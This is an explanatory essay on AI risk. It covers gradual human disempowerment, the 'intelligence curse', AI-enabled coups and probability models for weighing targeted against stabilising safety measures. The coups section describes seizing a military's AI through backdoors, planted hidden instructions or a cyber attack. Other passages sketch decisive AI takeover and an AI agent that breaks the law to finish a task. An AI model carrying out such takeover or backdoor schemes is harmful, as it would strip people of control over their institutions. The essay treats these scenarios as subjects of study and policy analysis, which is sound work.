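Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to do the rest. A calculator does arithmetic, but someone has to know which sum to do. AI may be able to do both, in which case workers can't simply move on to harder tasks. A reader commenting on *Maybe job displacement is an extreme risk*, by the AI policy researcher Jess Whittlestone, objected that nobody can list everything human minds can do. Reading and programming were once new, and people with AI may learn to do things nobody can imagine yet. But the reader also worried that change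 would come too fast for most people to adapt.

If AI replaces most work, people lose implicit control, and their explicit control weakens. Strikes fail when AI can do the strikers' jobs. An industry that decent people avoid can use AI instead. Customers with no wages have little to spend, so companies can ignore their boycotts. Elections may continue while politicians rely on AI to advise them, draft laws and interpret existing ones.

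AI could also worsen existing problems. Media companies already test which material holds people's attention, whether or not it is good for them. More capable AI would find people's weaknesses faster, and companies that used it would earn more.

People can lose control without anyone wanting them to. Companies that insist on human oversight may lose business to ones that don't. Training a person takes years, while copying an AI system takes only computing power. Employers face minimum wages, safety rules and social security contributions when they hire people, but few equivalent costs when they use AI. Once workers expect AI to take over an occupation, fewer of them train for it, so employers come to need the AI.

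Rising wages wouldn't show that the danger had passed. In a scenario that Kulveit and colleagues adapt from simulations by the economists Korinek and Suh, wages rise for a while as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse before AI has taken over all of them.

### How the economy, the state and culture affect one another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the same links that let these systems check one another can also spread harmful influence. States regulate companies and public opinion influences states, but for decades the tobacco industry used its wealth to shape both government policy and public attitudes. As AI companies grow richer, they can spend more on lobbying and persuasion, win more favorable laws, and grow richer still.

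Fixing one system can overload another. Suppose people lose their wages and the government supports them by taxing AI. They can still pay their bills, but they now depend on a government that no longer needs their taxes. If the government restricts AI-made propaganda to protect them, it gains power over what they hear. If voters get more direct power over the government, anyone who can use AI to shape opinion gains power too. Any of these measures might still be worth taking, but each relies more on an institution that AI is also changing.

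Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, asked why the three systems wouldn't keep one another good, given that they start out fairly good. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that companies, governments and audiences all have reasons to choose AI over people, so none of the systems can be relied on to repair the others. The disagreement is partly about how strong this shared pressure is, which nobody has measured.

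### Relative and absolute disempowerment

People could keep or even increase their wealth while their share of influence shrinks, which Kulveit and colleagues call *relative disempowerment*. For example, if people command all of an economy of size 100 and later command 200 out of 10,000, they are twice as rich but direct only 2% of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues draw a cultural parallel with Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art and traditions have in some ways never been more vibrant, even though they remain relatively marginal within the states around them.

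*Absolute disempowerment* means that people struggle to meet basic needs in a society that looks wealthy. Relative disempowerment can lead to it because some necessities are scarce. AI can make entertainment and advice nearly free, but it can't create much more land. If AI-run companies outbid people for land and energy, food and housing become harder to afford even as the economy grows.

Kulveit and colleagues regard relative disempowerment as a catastrophe because humanity would have lost the ability to choose what its resources are used for. People who would be content with comfort and no influence may disagree, but without influence they couldn't do much if the comfort stopped.

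### Why the powerful invest in people

Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that powerful organisations have two incentives to look after ordinary people: people provide a return, usually through taxes or profits, and people affect whether the powerful stay in power. These incentives apply to companies as well as governments. Technology firms, for example, offer free meals and laundry because skilled programmers can go elsewhere.

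The "curse" in the title refers to the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to do worse for their people than countries with more varied economies. A *rentier state*, one that lives mainly on income from such a resource, has less reason to educate people whose work it doesn't tax. Drago and Laine expect AI to create a stronger version of this incentive. Oil eventually runs out, which gives rulers some reason to develop other industries, and they still need people to pump and guard it. AI keeps improving, and could do the pumping and guarding too. Oil states have turned out very differently from one another, so the incentive puts pressure on governments but doesn't determine the outcome.

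Some people argue that some jobs will survive because parents will always want human teachers. Drago and Laine reply that parents may want teachers, but nobody powerful will have a reason to pay for the schools. That reply is too strong if parents still vote or have money. They also attribute modern prosperity and freedom partly to the moral and political changes that followed the Enlightenment and to the wealth that made generosity affordable. AI would probably add to that wealth.

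### One state's budget

The following figures for an imaginary country show how the incentive could change. The starting share for company taxes is close to 11.5%, the 2022 average that Drago and Laine give for members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. By the last stage, five AI companies of equal size pay all the company tax.

| Source of revenue | Today | Partly automated | Mostly automated |
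|---|---|---|---|
| Workers' wages and spending | 80 | 60 | 20 |
| Company profits | 12 | 60 | 170 |
| Other | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 130 | 200 |
| Share from company profits | 12% | 46% | 85% |

Suppose the government can spend 3 on a training programme that will raise its revenue from workers by 5%. Today the programme would bring in 4, for a net gain of 1. In the partly automated economy it would bring in 3 and break even. In the mostly automated economy it would bring in 1, for a net loss of 2. By then the government would be twice as rich and could afford the programme more easily, but it would no longer have a financial reason to fund it.

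Bargaining power changes as well. In the last stage, a strike by every worker in the country would cost the government 10% of its revenue. If one of the five AI companies moved abroad, the government would lose 17%, so a finance minister would probably respond to the company before the workers.

Drago and Laine suggest watching for this shift in real budgets. By their figures, Norway gets about 30% of its state revenue from oil and Saudi Arabia about 75%, and they would take a move towards such proportions as a sign that the curse was beginning. But the two countries govern themselves very differently, so the proportion can't be used to predict how a government will behave. The calculation also leaves out elections. A government may fund the training at a loss for as long as it has to win them.

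### Coups that need few people

People could also lose their hold on power suddenly. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) describe how a small group could use AI to seize power. Seizing or keeping power has always required cooperation from soldiers, police and officials, any of whom can refuse. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that a dictator would no longer need their cooperation if AI that follows his commands could perform the key functions of the state.

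AI would also make plots easier to keep secret because they would need fewer people. If a coup needs 100 conspirators, and each has an independent 3% chance of exposing it, the chance that nobody does is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. With five conspirators, it is about 86%. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a hypothetical case in which an executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to their company's next AI system. Without oversight, they could use it to gain power for themselves. Someone who stole the system could do the same.

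Automated armed forces could give plotters another way to seize power. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, they might take over a military's AI through political manoeuvring, a cyber attack, a backdoor, or instructions planted by an insider. If an army runs on copies of one AI system, a single hidden instruction could be enough to take control of it, whereas plotters in a human army have to win over many officers.

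Power could also come from a lead in economic growth. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers a group that is further along the same growth curve as everyone else. If economies grow by 5% a year, a group one year ahead is 5% richer than the rest. If AI speeds up growth so that economies double every year, the same one-year lead makes the group twice as rich. The group could then use patents, or its influence over regulation, to make a temporary lead permanent.

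Coups have plotters and identifiable steps, so targeted measures such as searching military software for hidden instructions can help. But the general protection against coups is that the powerful need the cooperation of many people, who can refuse. Gradual disempowerment erodes this same protection. A government that automates its army to save money makes a coup easier even if nobody is planning one.

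### Ways to keep people's leverage

Shared ownership would preserve people's incomes. Davidson suggests that governments tax AI, give everyone a share of the money, and require them to invest it and spend only the returns. Someone who received $200,000 and earned 5% on it would have $10,000 a year, and the government wouldn't have to decide each year whether to keep paying. The main danger is that owners rely on the state to enforce their property rights. A commenter pointed out in reply to Davidson that a worker who loses their savings can earn more, while a pensioner who loses their pension may starve. In an economy without wages, almost everyone is in the pensioner's position. The commenter also noted that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in the leading private AI companies.

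A more ambitious aim is to keep people's work valuable. Drago and Laine want developers to build tools that need a skilled person, such as interfaces that let someone direct AI quickly, or models that a small business can adapt with its own knowledge. Later, each person might have AI agents that depend on that person's judgment, and the state would tax the person's income. If this worked, governments and companies would still have reason to invest in people. The plan also involves spreading capable AI widely, which has its own dangers.

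Drago and Laine admit that this can't last forever, and that it may mostly reward the most talented. It may also end sooner than they hoped. In April 2025 they expected it to be almost seven years before AI could complete month-long software tasks 80% of the time. They based this on measurements by the research organisation METR, which then showed the length of tasks AI could complete doubling every seven months. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, METR estimated that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024, measured at a 50% success rate. If growth at the 80% success rate sped up by the same factor, the seven years would shrink to about three.

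Whittlestone asks whether people should keep certain jobs in politics, the economy and infrastructure to keep humanity in control of its affairs, rather than to protect the workers' livelihoods. This would preserve people's ability to refuse to cooperate, so it makes most sense for soldiers, judges and election officials, and much less for people who process invoices. It fails if the people in those jobs approve whatever the AI recommends. Davidson thinks keeping people in charge of everything could be a serious mistake if well-aligned AI would make better decisions, and compares it to letting a ten-year-old decide.

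Limits on concentrated control would preserve people's ability to remove whoever is in charge. Kulveit and colleagues suggest restricting AI systems' ability to own assets and act alone, and giving people AI delegates that represent their interests. Drago and Laine oppose putting one authority in charge of all advanced AI, even for safety's sake, because that authority might never give up its power. They would rather make society harder to attack, so that governments have less reason to centralise.

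Even so, Kulveit and colleagues concede that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment. They expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps, because the incentive to evade a rule grows with the value of the activity it forbids. They also say nobody has a compelling picture of a society that uses highly capable AI and keeps people influential. This is a serious disadvantage compared with DNA screening, where a regulator knows what success would look like, and it makes the case for research and measurement stronger than the case for any large programme. They propose measuring quantities such as AI's share of the economy and the fraction of major company decisions made mainly by AI.

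### Income is not power

The most familiar answer to job losses is a basic income, a regular payment to everyone. Whittlestone objects that such proposals deal with how people without jobs would get the money they need, but not with how they would have any power.

In its last stage, the imaginary state has twice its original revenue and could pay every household generously. Suppose it then postpones an election. Workers could once have threatened to strike, but people living on a basic income have no labor to withhold, and the government can cut off protesters' payments. Trials of cash payments show what people do with extra money, but they can't show whether a population that lived on such payments could still make its government respond to its demands.

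Shared ownership helps somewhat, because a government would find it harder to seize people's savings than to trim a benefit. But people can own something without controlling it. A reply to Davidson by a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* gives the example of Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. Kings once had a large say in what its predecessors collected and could spend the money. It still collects in the king's name, but he has almost no say over the revenue. Citizens might have similarly little control over an AI economy they owned, unless their shares came with votes that companies had to respect.

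Money still helps in a political struggle. People with secure incomes can pay for lawyers, newspapers and parties, while hungry people have more urgent concerns. A basic income could therefore help people defend their influence, though it can't replace the influence they had as workers.

### Why would leaders lose control of obedient AI?

Davidson accepts that most people could lose their influence, but he doubts that everyone would as long as AI stays aligned with its owners. Someone has to own the AI systems, and if the systems earn no wages, their human owners get all the income. If the systems do earn wages, copying them is so cheap that competition may push those wages down to the cost of running them, leaving the systems with no savings. Governments could also tax whatever the systems earned.

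Davidson makes a similar argument about political leaders. A few countries and companies lead in AI, and perhaps dozens of people control them. If their AI is truthful, it will warn them that they are about to lose control, and they will have strong reasons to cooperate to prevent it. They would also deal with one another repeatedly, so each could punish anyone who broke an agreement. Davidson guesses that everyone being disempowered despite aligned AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

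The co-author who replied asked whom the AI would be aligned to. If a government's AI serves the state as an institution, officials may end up approving decisions they don't really make. If it serves the president personally, the country has become a dictatorship. The co-author also doubted that high officials control large institutions even now, and again used the British monarchy as an example. Another commenter objected that kings didn't lose their power peacefully. Charles I was executed, James II was deposed, and later kings gave up power partly to avoid the same fate. On this reading, the example fits a violent AI takeover better than a gradual one.

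Leaders might also give up control knowingly. In an example from one reply, a ruler accepts a hundred years of wealth and power, after which his AI inherits everything. If several rulers make this bargain, others may have to do the same to keep up. Less well-aligned AI might also be cheaper or more capable, in which case competition could keep companies from building the safer kind even though they know how.

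Davidson tried to make the best case against his own view and found it more convincing than he had expected. In his scenario, AI systems serve people badly without seeking power. They give their owners a little value and spend over 99% of the resources on activities that are worthless by human standards. People adopt beliefs that excuse this, and companies stop offering AI that contradicts those beliefs. He still thought changes on that scale were unlikely.

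His objection weakens the case for stabilising measures less than it weakens the claim that all of humanity would lose control. For someone with no job, no useful vote and no way to protest, it makes little difference whether AI systems or a few hundred people run the world. But if a few people would stay in charge, limits on concentrated control become more urgent than limits on AI ownership.

### The price of holding back

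A country that keeps people in important roles may fall behind one that doesn't. If its economy grows by 2% a year and its rival's grows by 8%, the rival's economy will roughly triple relative to its own in 20 years. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the countries with the strongest economies could end up being those whose people have the least influence.

Drago and Laine draw on work by MacInnes and colleagues to explain why a useful technology can leave people worse off. A technology may allow societies that treat people better than any before. But if it also allows harsher societies that are stronger in war or trade, the kinder ones may have to copy them or lose. Bronze weapons, for example, were so scarce that they gave power to a small warrior elite, while iron later armed large parts of the population.

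Davidson is more hopeful about agreements to hold back, because so few countries and companies lead in AI and governments can regulate the companies. But he says agreements could still fail. One country's AI might have to inspect all of another country's training data and code to be sure that the other's AI will keep a promise. The other country would refuse, in case the inspecting AI passed on its secrets. Countries may also fail to agree on how to divide the gains from a deal, even if all of them would benefit.

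This favours remedies that barely slow economic growth. A rule that companies must employ human clerks makes them less efficient every year. Giving citizens shares in AI companies mainly changes who receives the profits, although companies might move abroad to avoid a tax that funds the shares.

### Slow remedies and fast takeovers

An ownership fund that takes 20 years to build would not help against a coup or an AI takeover in year three. Drago and Laine's plan suits the future they expect, in which AI advances gradually and several rivals are close together. They acknowledge that if an AI system could improve itself extremely fast, preventing anyone from creating a rogue one would matter more than spreading AI widely. Their plan also includes targeted work such as DNA screening and alignment research, partly because a catastrophe could give governments an excuse to take sweeping powers.

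Davidson argues that work on gradual disempowerment can wait because the danger is slow. People will understand it better once it begins, and they will have better AI to help them respond. He would work first on coups and AI takeovers, which don't allow such a delay. But people need influence to win any of these remedies, and they could lose it while they wait. In the imaginary state, workers who want a share of AI profits can threaten 80% of the government's revenue today, but only 10% in the last stage.

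Stabilising measures may also limit the damage when targeted ones fail. In the same discussion, one participant observed that even terrible governments mostly haven't starved or killed a large fraction of their citizens, and attributed this to the governments' economic need for people. If that's right, a bad ruler or a badly aligned AI system would be much less dangerous while still dependent on human workers.

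### People whom present conditions already fail

Preserving the present arrangement is not an attractive goal for people it treats badly. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that markets support human trafficking, and that states have seized property and committed genocide while depending entirely on human labour. They argue that this dependence still limits how badly a system can treat people, because a system that can't meet basic human needs eventually collapses. The limit doesn't protect people who die before the collapse, and Kulveit and colleagues don't claim that existing systems are just.

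Slavery is a harder case for the incentive argument. Slave owners needed the people they enslaved, and used that need as a reason to control them by force. Being needed protects people only if they can refuse or leave, so a measure that kept everyone employed but made it impossible to quit would not preserve that protection.

Many countries support retired people, and disabled people who can't work, although they bring in little revenue. Votes, laws, family ties and moral beliefs help protect them. Whittlestone sees a possible alliance between people who worry about groups that society already marginalises and people who worry about humanity losing power to machines, because both need to know how people can have power that doesn't depend on their work. Retired people's votes and disabled people's legal rights already give them some power of this kind, and neither would automatically disappear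 if wages did.

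## What formal models say about combining the two

People with limited money often have to choose between closing one pathway and making every pathway a little less likely. Probability models help compare these options by expressing both results in percentage points of total risk. The risk estimates have to come from elsewhere, but the models show which facts the choice depends on.

### Adding up the pathways

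If several pathways could each end in catastrophe, a society stays safe only by avoiding all of them. When the pathways are independent, meaning that one happening makes the others neither more nor less likely, the chances of avoiding each one multiply:

Total risk = 1 − (1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × … × (1 − rₙ)

Each r is the chance that one pathway leads to catastrophe within some period. Take some invented figures. Analysts have listed three pathways, with risks of 4%, 3% and 2%, and everything nobody has listed adds 6%. The total is 1 − (0.96 × 0.97 × 0.98 × 0.94), or about 14.2%. A targeted measure that completely removes the 4% pathway brings this down to 10.6%. A stabilising measure that cuts every risk by a quarter, including the unlisted ones, brings it down to 10.8%. That is almost a tie, and a different figure for the unlisted risk breaks it:

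| Unlisted risk | Total risk now | After removing the 4% pathway | After cutting every risk by a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.7% | 5.9% | 7.3% |
| 6% | 14.2% | 10.6% | 10.8% |
| 12% | 19.7% | 16.3% | 15.0% |

Removing the 4% pathway lowers the total by 3 to 4 percentage points in every row. The stabilising measure lowers it by 2.4 points in the top row and 4.7 in the bottom row, where it does more because it also reduces unlisted risks. With these figures, the stabilising measure lowers the total more than removing the pathway does once the unlisted risk exceeds about 6.7%.

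Doing both lowers the middle row to 8.0%. The stabilising measure then removes only 2.6 points, compared with 3.4 on its own, because the other measure has already eliminated one of the risks it would have reduced. The two approaches are partial substitutes, but adopting one is only a weak reason to skip the other.

### Costs, leaks and correlations

Costs can reverse the ranking. In the bottom row, the stabilising measure removes 1.4 times as much risk as the targeted one, so it is better value only if it costs less than 1.4 times as much. In the top row, it is better value only if it costs less than about 60% as much. Changing how a state raises revenue probably costs far more than checking DNA orders, so a small funder may reduce more risk through targeted work even if unlisted dangers are large.

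However, few targeted measures remove a pathway completely. If the measure in the example halves the 4% risk, the total risk falls to 12.4%, a much smaller reduction than the stabilising measure achieves. To match the stabilising measure in the middle row, it would have to remove about 95% of the pathway's risk.

Assuming that a stabilising measure cuts every risk by a quarter is also generous to the stabilising side. *No Place to Hide?*, a study of which parts of the world are most resilient to seven kinds of global catastrophe, including nuclear war, pandemics and large cyber attacks, found nowhere that is resilient to all of them. The features that helped most often were isolation, self-sufficiency, good government and decentralisation, and many of these conflict. Suppose a stabilising measure cuts the other risks by a quarter but raises the 4% risk to 6%. The total then falls only to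 13.6%, so most of the benefit is lost.

Another convenient assumption is that risks are independent. According to *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice*, a set of reading notes on Toby Ord's 2020 book about existential risk, Ord expects some positive correlation between most pairs of risks. He recommends checking a conclusion by assuming that the risks are independent, then fully correlated, then fully anti-correlated.

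In the example, full correlation means that whenever a smaller risk would have struck, every larger one would have too. The total is then the largest risk, 6%. Removing the 4% pathway does not lower the total, because an unlisted danger would have destroyed the same societies anyway, while the stabilising measure lowers it to 4.5%. Full anti-correlation means that the risks never coincide, so they add up to 15%. Removing the pathway leaves 11%, and the stabilising measure leaves 11.25%. The real world is presumably somewhere in between, but the more correlated the risks are, the better stabilising measures look.

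### Risk factors and security factors

Risks can be correlated because they share a cause. Ord calls a condition that raises the chance of existential catastrophe an *existential risk factor*, whether or not it could cause a catastrophe by itself. An *existential security factor* lowers that chance. His examples of risk factors include economic stagnation, environmental collapse and a breakdown of the international order. His security factors include peace between great powers and strong institutions for avoiding existential risk, and he thinks ordinary social goods such as education probably count too.

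Ord measures a factor's importance by comparing the total risk with what it would be without that factor. He asks readers how much of their own estimate of existential risk over the next hundred years would disappear if they knew that the great powers would not go to war. His own answer was about a tenth. He put the total risk at one in six, so great-power war contributes about 1.7 percentage points, more than most of the specific risks in his book.

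This puts conditions and pathways on the same scale, but adding the two would double-count risk, because the 1.7 points from war are already included in the figures for engineered pandemics, AI and other risks. If a catastrophe required both a war and a reckless release of AI, removing either would prevent it, so the full risk would be attributed to each.

In Ord's question about war, learning that the great powers will stay at peace for a century would mean that wars won't cause a catastrophe, but it would also be evidence that their leaders are cautious and cooperate well. Preventing wars by some other means might therefore remove less than a tenth of the risk. Ord draws a similar distinction about climate change, where cutting emissions lowered the risk, whereas finding that the climate is less sensitive to emissions than feared showed that the risk had been lower all along.

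Ord also proposes that when risks are equally tractable, or nobody knows which is more tractable, each should get a share of the money in proportion to its contribution to the total risk. In the original example, unlisted dangers make up 6 of the 15 points, so they would get 40% of the budget. Because nobody can spend money on blocking an unknown pathway, that 40% would have to go to stabilising measures or to people who look for pathways missing from the list.

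Disaster researchers separate a danger from the conditions around it differently. *Governing Boring Apocalypses* (Liu, Lauta and Maas, 2024) defines existential risk as hazard × vulnerability × exposure. The hazard is the external source of harm, such as a new virus. Vulnerability is a weakness in society, such as public distrust of health officials, and exposure is the extent to which the hazard can reach that weakness. Halving any of the three halves the risk from that hazard. But the same distrust also makes a cyber attack or a food shortage worse, so reducing it lowers several risks at once.

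Liu and colleagues worry that a simple technical fix for one hazard can give policymakers a false sense of security, or give those who lack political will an excuse to do nothing more. A fix can also increase other risks. In their example, AI surveillance helps governments catch someone engineering a pandemic. It could also help a totalitarian regime find its opponents, and it could upset nuclear deterrence by revealing where a rival keeps its weapons.

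### Three layers of defence

A similar multiplication applies to the stages of a single catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, describe three layers of defence. *Prevention* keeps a catastrophe from starting, *response* keeps it from becoming global, and *resilience* allows some people to survive a global catastrophe and rebuild. A risk causes extinction only by getting past all three:

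p = c × g × e

Here c is the chance that prevention fails and a catastrophe begins, g is the chance that it then becomes global, and e is the chance that the global catastrophe then leads to extinction. Each probability is conditional on the earlier layers having failed, so they can be multiplied even if the failures are related. The formula for several pathways, however, requires independence.

If c is 10%, g is 20% and e is 5%, the chance of extinction is their product, 0.1%. As with Carlsmith's premises, halving any one figure halves the result, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues advise comparing how many times people could halve each figure rather than how many percentage points they could remove. Some figures are close to 100% and very hard to halve. For example, a large asteroid impact does global damage almost immediately, so it makes more sense to spend on deflecting asteroids and securing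 food supplies than on trying to stop the damage from spreading.

AI agents that set out to kill everyone are another special case. Such an agent can anticipate where people will hide, which weakens resilience, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suggest that it might also gain its power in a single jump, which leaves little time to respond. The main defence is therefore prevention. An engineered virus spreads through many small steps, so an early response can do much to contain it, and remote communities may escape it altogether. How a budget is divided among prevention, response and resilience should therefore depend on the pathway.

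When every layer has a decent chance of working, a large budget should cover all of them, because each layer gets harder to improve as more is spent on it. Suppose that halving any layer's chance of failure costs $10 million the first time and $20 million the second. With $30 million, a funder could halve one layer's chance of failure twice, leaving a quarter of the original risk, or halve all three layers' chances once, leaving an eighth. A funder with only $10 million can pay for one halving, and should choose the layer where it costs least. So a small foundation can reasonably specialise, while a government or the world as a whole should spread its spending.

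Some background conditions affect every layer of defence. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the example of bad global governance, which weakens humanity's defences without threatening extinction by itself. If better governance made each of the three layers 20% less likely to fail, the risk would fall by nearly half, since 0.8³ is about 0.51. Cutting the risk by a quarter, as in the earlier example, would take an improvement of only about 9% in each layer. This is probably the best formal argument for stabilising measures, but it applies only to conditions that improve all three layers.

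One disaster can also disable the defences against another. The deadliest accident in aviation history happened when two planes collided on a runway. Airports normally keep taxiing planes away from those taking off, but a terrorist bombing at another airport had diverted so many flights to this one that it was too congested to do so. Someone studying runway collisions would have had little reason to list a bombing at another airport as a possible cause.

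The model fits some AI catastrophes badly. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues wrote about extinction, and their resilience layer relies on survivors rebuilding. If people survive but permanently lose control of their future, having more survivors doesn't help, so protection depends almost entirely on prevention and response. The model also ignores interactions between layers. For example, travel restrictions might slow a pandemic but delay research on a treatment. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also leave open whether extra money does more good against specific risks, whole classes of risk, or underlying risk factors, which is the question that matters most here.

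### Slow damage and a modest shock

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. A *decisive* catastrophe is abrupt, as when an AI system far more capable than humans takes the world's resources to pursue its own goal. An *accumulative* catastrophe follows a series of smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society, until an event it could once have survived causes a collapse it can't recover from.

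She treats the world as a system of interacting parts and concentrates on the economy, politics and the military. A disturbance in one part spreads to those connected to it, and feedback can make it bigger. For example, a government increases surveillance, citizens resist, and the government responds with more surveillance. Past some threshold, a small disturbance can change the whole system.

In her scenario for 2040, AI-made propaganda has ruined public debate, insecure household devices give criminals a way into power grids, governments spy on everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. None of these problems is fatal, but then an AI-driven cyber attack cuts the power on three continents. Already unstable markets crash, and riots follow. Governments can't organise a response because people no longer trust official information, and regional conflicts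 grow into larger wars.

In a decisive catastrophe, a single system that can reach almost every part of society does the damage, and nothing slows it down. In Kasirzadeh's accumulative scenario, many systems each damage a few sectors, and the damage grows because the weakened sectors weaken one another. The accumulative scenario also differs from gradual disempowerment, in which people could lose their influence without any collapse, even while the economy boomed.

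Kasirzadeh gives no equations, but a toy model with invented numbers shows the mechanism. A society can at first absorb a shock of size 100. Disruptions reduce that capacity by 8 points a year, while repairs restore 5% of the remaining capacity. In the first year, the society loses 8 points and regains 5. Repairs shrink as capacity falls, so the decline speeds up. At the start, a shock of size 40 does no lasting harm. After 15 years, capacity is down to about 35, and the same shock makes the society collapse.

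Preventing the last shock, which an investigator might blame, would only have left the society vulnerable to the next one. It helps more to reduce the yearly damage, and to do so early. Cutting the damage from 8 points to 5 at the start would keep the capacity at 100 indefinitely. After ten years, repairs restore only about 3 points a year, so the same cut would only delay the point of danger from year 15 to about year 20. This counts against Tom Davidson's suggestion that work on slow dangers can wait, but only if damaged societies get worse at repairing themselves. Davidson expected people to have better AI to help them by then, which could make repairs faster.

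Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, uses banking to explain why such a decline can go unnoticed. Over decades of deregulation, banks held less cash in reserve. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so the system kept working and nothing prompted regulators to tighten the rules. Once reserves were low enough, the system could no longer withstand a shock. Waiting for a warning accident, a strategy that Cappelen and colleagues found promising, works poorly against this kind of risk because the accidents stay small until it is too late. After the financial crisis, central banks began to rely on stress tests, which estimate how banks would cope with a shock. Vredenburgh wants comparable tests of how vulnerable societies are to AI, but says researchers still need to develop them.

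She also points out that risk can build up without any single decision looking dangerous. If each of 100 decisions to deploy AI adds an independent 0.1% risk, the total is 9.5%. A regulator who looks at each decision separately will approve all of them, even if they might have rejected the whole set.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out or losing its future. She replies that today's societies are much more tightly connected, citing how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies around the world. That example shows that shocks spread, but not that a collapse would be permanent, and most countries recovered from the pandemic without anything like a collapse. Another objection is that her hypothesis is too complex to be useful. She answers that it implies people should look for thresholds and early signs of instability. She also recommends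 central, international control of the most advanced AI for decisive risks, and a network of bodies that monitor separate sectors and share data for accumulative risks.

### Risks that come back every year

How long a reduction in risk lasts matters as much as its size. If the risk of existential catastrophe stays at 1% a year, the cumulative risk passes 50% after 69 years and reaches about 63% after a century.

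Temporary measures do surprisingly little against a risk like this:

| Yearly risk | Risk over 100 years |
|---|---|
| 1% throughout | 63% |
| 0.5% for ten years, then 1% | 62% |
| Zero for ten years, then 1% | 60% |
| 0.9% throughout | 60% |
| 0.5% throughout | 39% |
| 1% in the first year, then falling by 5% each year | 18% |

Eliminating the risk for a decade does about as much good as cutting it by a tenth for the whole century. This favours stabilising measures, if they last. An ownership fund or a constitutional limit on power might still work in eighty years, whereas a filter designed for today's AI models probably won't. But institutions also decay, and a targeted rule can last if somebody keeps updating it.

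*What is existential security* describes the goal that Ord calls *existential security*, a state in which existential risk is low and stays low. The yearly risk can be above zero, but it has to keep trending downwards or be extremely low and roughly stable. A downward trend also has to be fast enough to limit the total risk. In the last row of the table, the total levels off at about 18% because the later risks become negligible. If the yearly risk is constant, even at a very low level, the total keeps rising towards 100%.

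Temporary safeguards look much better if the danger is temporary too. Suppose the 1% yearly risk will last only ten years, because by then people will have learned to build AI safely. The total risk is 9.6%, and a safeguard that halves the yearly risk for those ten years lowers it to 4.9%. If the danger instead stayed constant for a century, the same ten-year safeguard would lower the total risk by about 2 percentage points, from 63%. People who think the world has to get through a short dangerous period therefore have good reason to support short-lived measures. If the danger is expected to continue, the case for those measures depends more on what they would give people time to build.

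### What the models can't settle

All of these results depend on the numbers put into the models. For natural dangers, some of those numbers can be estimated from history. In 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, Ord argues that *Homo sapiens*, which has existed for about 2,000 centuries, would almost certainly have died out if natural extinction risk had been 1% per century. The chance of surviving that long would have been about two in a billion. He infers that the natural risk per century is probably below one in 2,000. The argument doesn't work for dangers that people have only recently created, because humanity has no long record of surviving them. *Extinction of the human species*, a research review, likewise finds that natural extinction is very unlikely and that estimates for man-made threats are far more uncertain.

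Even careful estimates of AI risk vary widely, as Carlsmith's low and high figures for a single argument showed. But the choice between the two approaches depends mostly on other numbers, which are even less certain. The unlisted risk determined the result of the first example, and by definition nobody has analysed the pathways that produce it. The effect of better conditions matters just as much. If they cut every risk by 10% rather than 25%, the total in the first example falls only from 14.2% to 12.9%, and removing the 4% pathway is clearly better. No experiment has measured this effect for a whole society, and Kasirzadeh acknowledges that researchers have yet to simulate accumulative risk or find a way to quantify it.

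Evidence is easier to get for targeted measures than for stabilising ones. A regulator can count how many disguised DNA orders get past screening and put that figure into a model. An analyst who includes only effects with good evidence will in practice set the benefit of stabilising measures at zero, which can bias the comparison, but guessing a large benefit would be no better.

A planner can instead ask what would have to be true for each choice to be right. In the first example, the planner would judge whether unlisted dangers add up to more than 6.7%, and whether better conditions could cut every risk by a quarter. People may still disagree about both, but historical cases and economic data can provide some evidence on the second.

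## Where the two approaches work against each other

With AI, people often can't block a pathway without also changing the conditions around it, although they can in the simplest models. Confining the most capable systems to a few companies keeps them away from terrorists but concentrates power. Publishing the systems spreads power but also gives terrorists access to them.

This conflict comes mainly from measures that restrict AI itself. DNA screening avoids it because it leaves everyone's access to AI unchanged. How serious the conflict is depends on how quickly AI will change the world and whether people could recover from the worst mistakes.

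### Resilience instead of nonproliferation

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue against *nonproliferation*, by which they mean policies that limit who can get powerful AI, such as export controls on chips, licences to build AI models, and bans on releasing models for anyone to download. They would rather governments invest in *resilience*, a society's capacity to absorb a shock, adapt and recover.

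Their argument relies on AI spreading slowly, over decades, as electricity did. A laboratory can improve an AI model in months, but a hospital has to test the model, retrain its staff and satisfy regulators before using it. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electricity did little for productivity. Factory owners didn't gain much from it until they redesigned their buildings around production lines. Failures also slow adoption. The software company Epic's sepsis prediction tool looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the signs it used was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

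Narayanan and Kapoor also cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The survey is too old to settle how fast AI is spreading now, but it does show that many people can try a tool without relying on it.

If AI spreads slowly, people have time to catch dangerous systems while they are still doing minor jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it stole them or ignored traffic laws, its owners would shut it down long before anyone trusted it with a factory.

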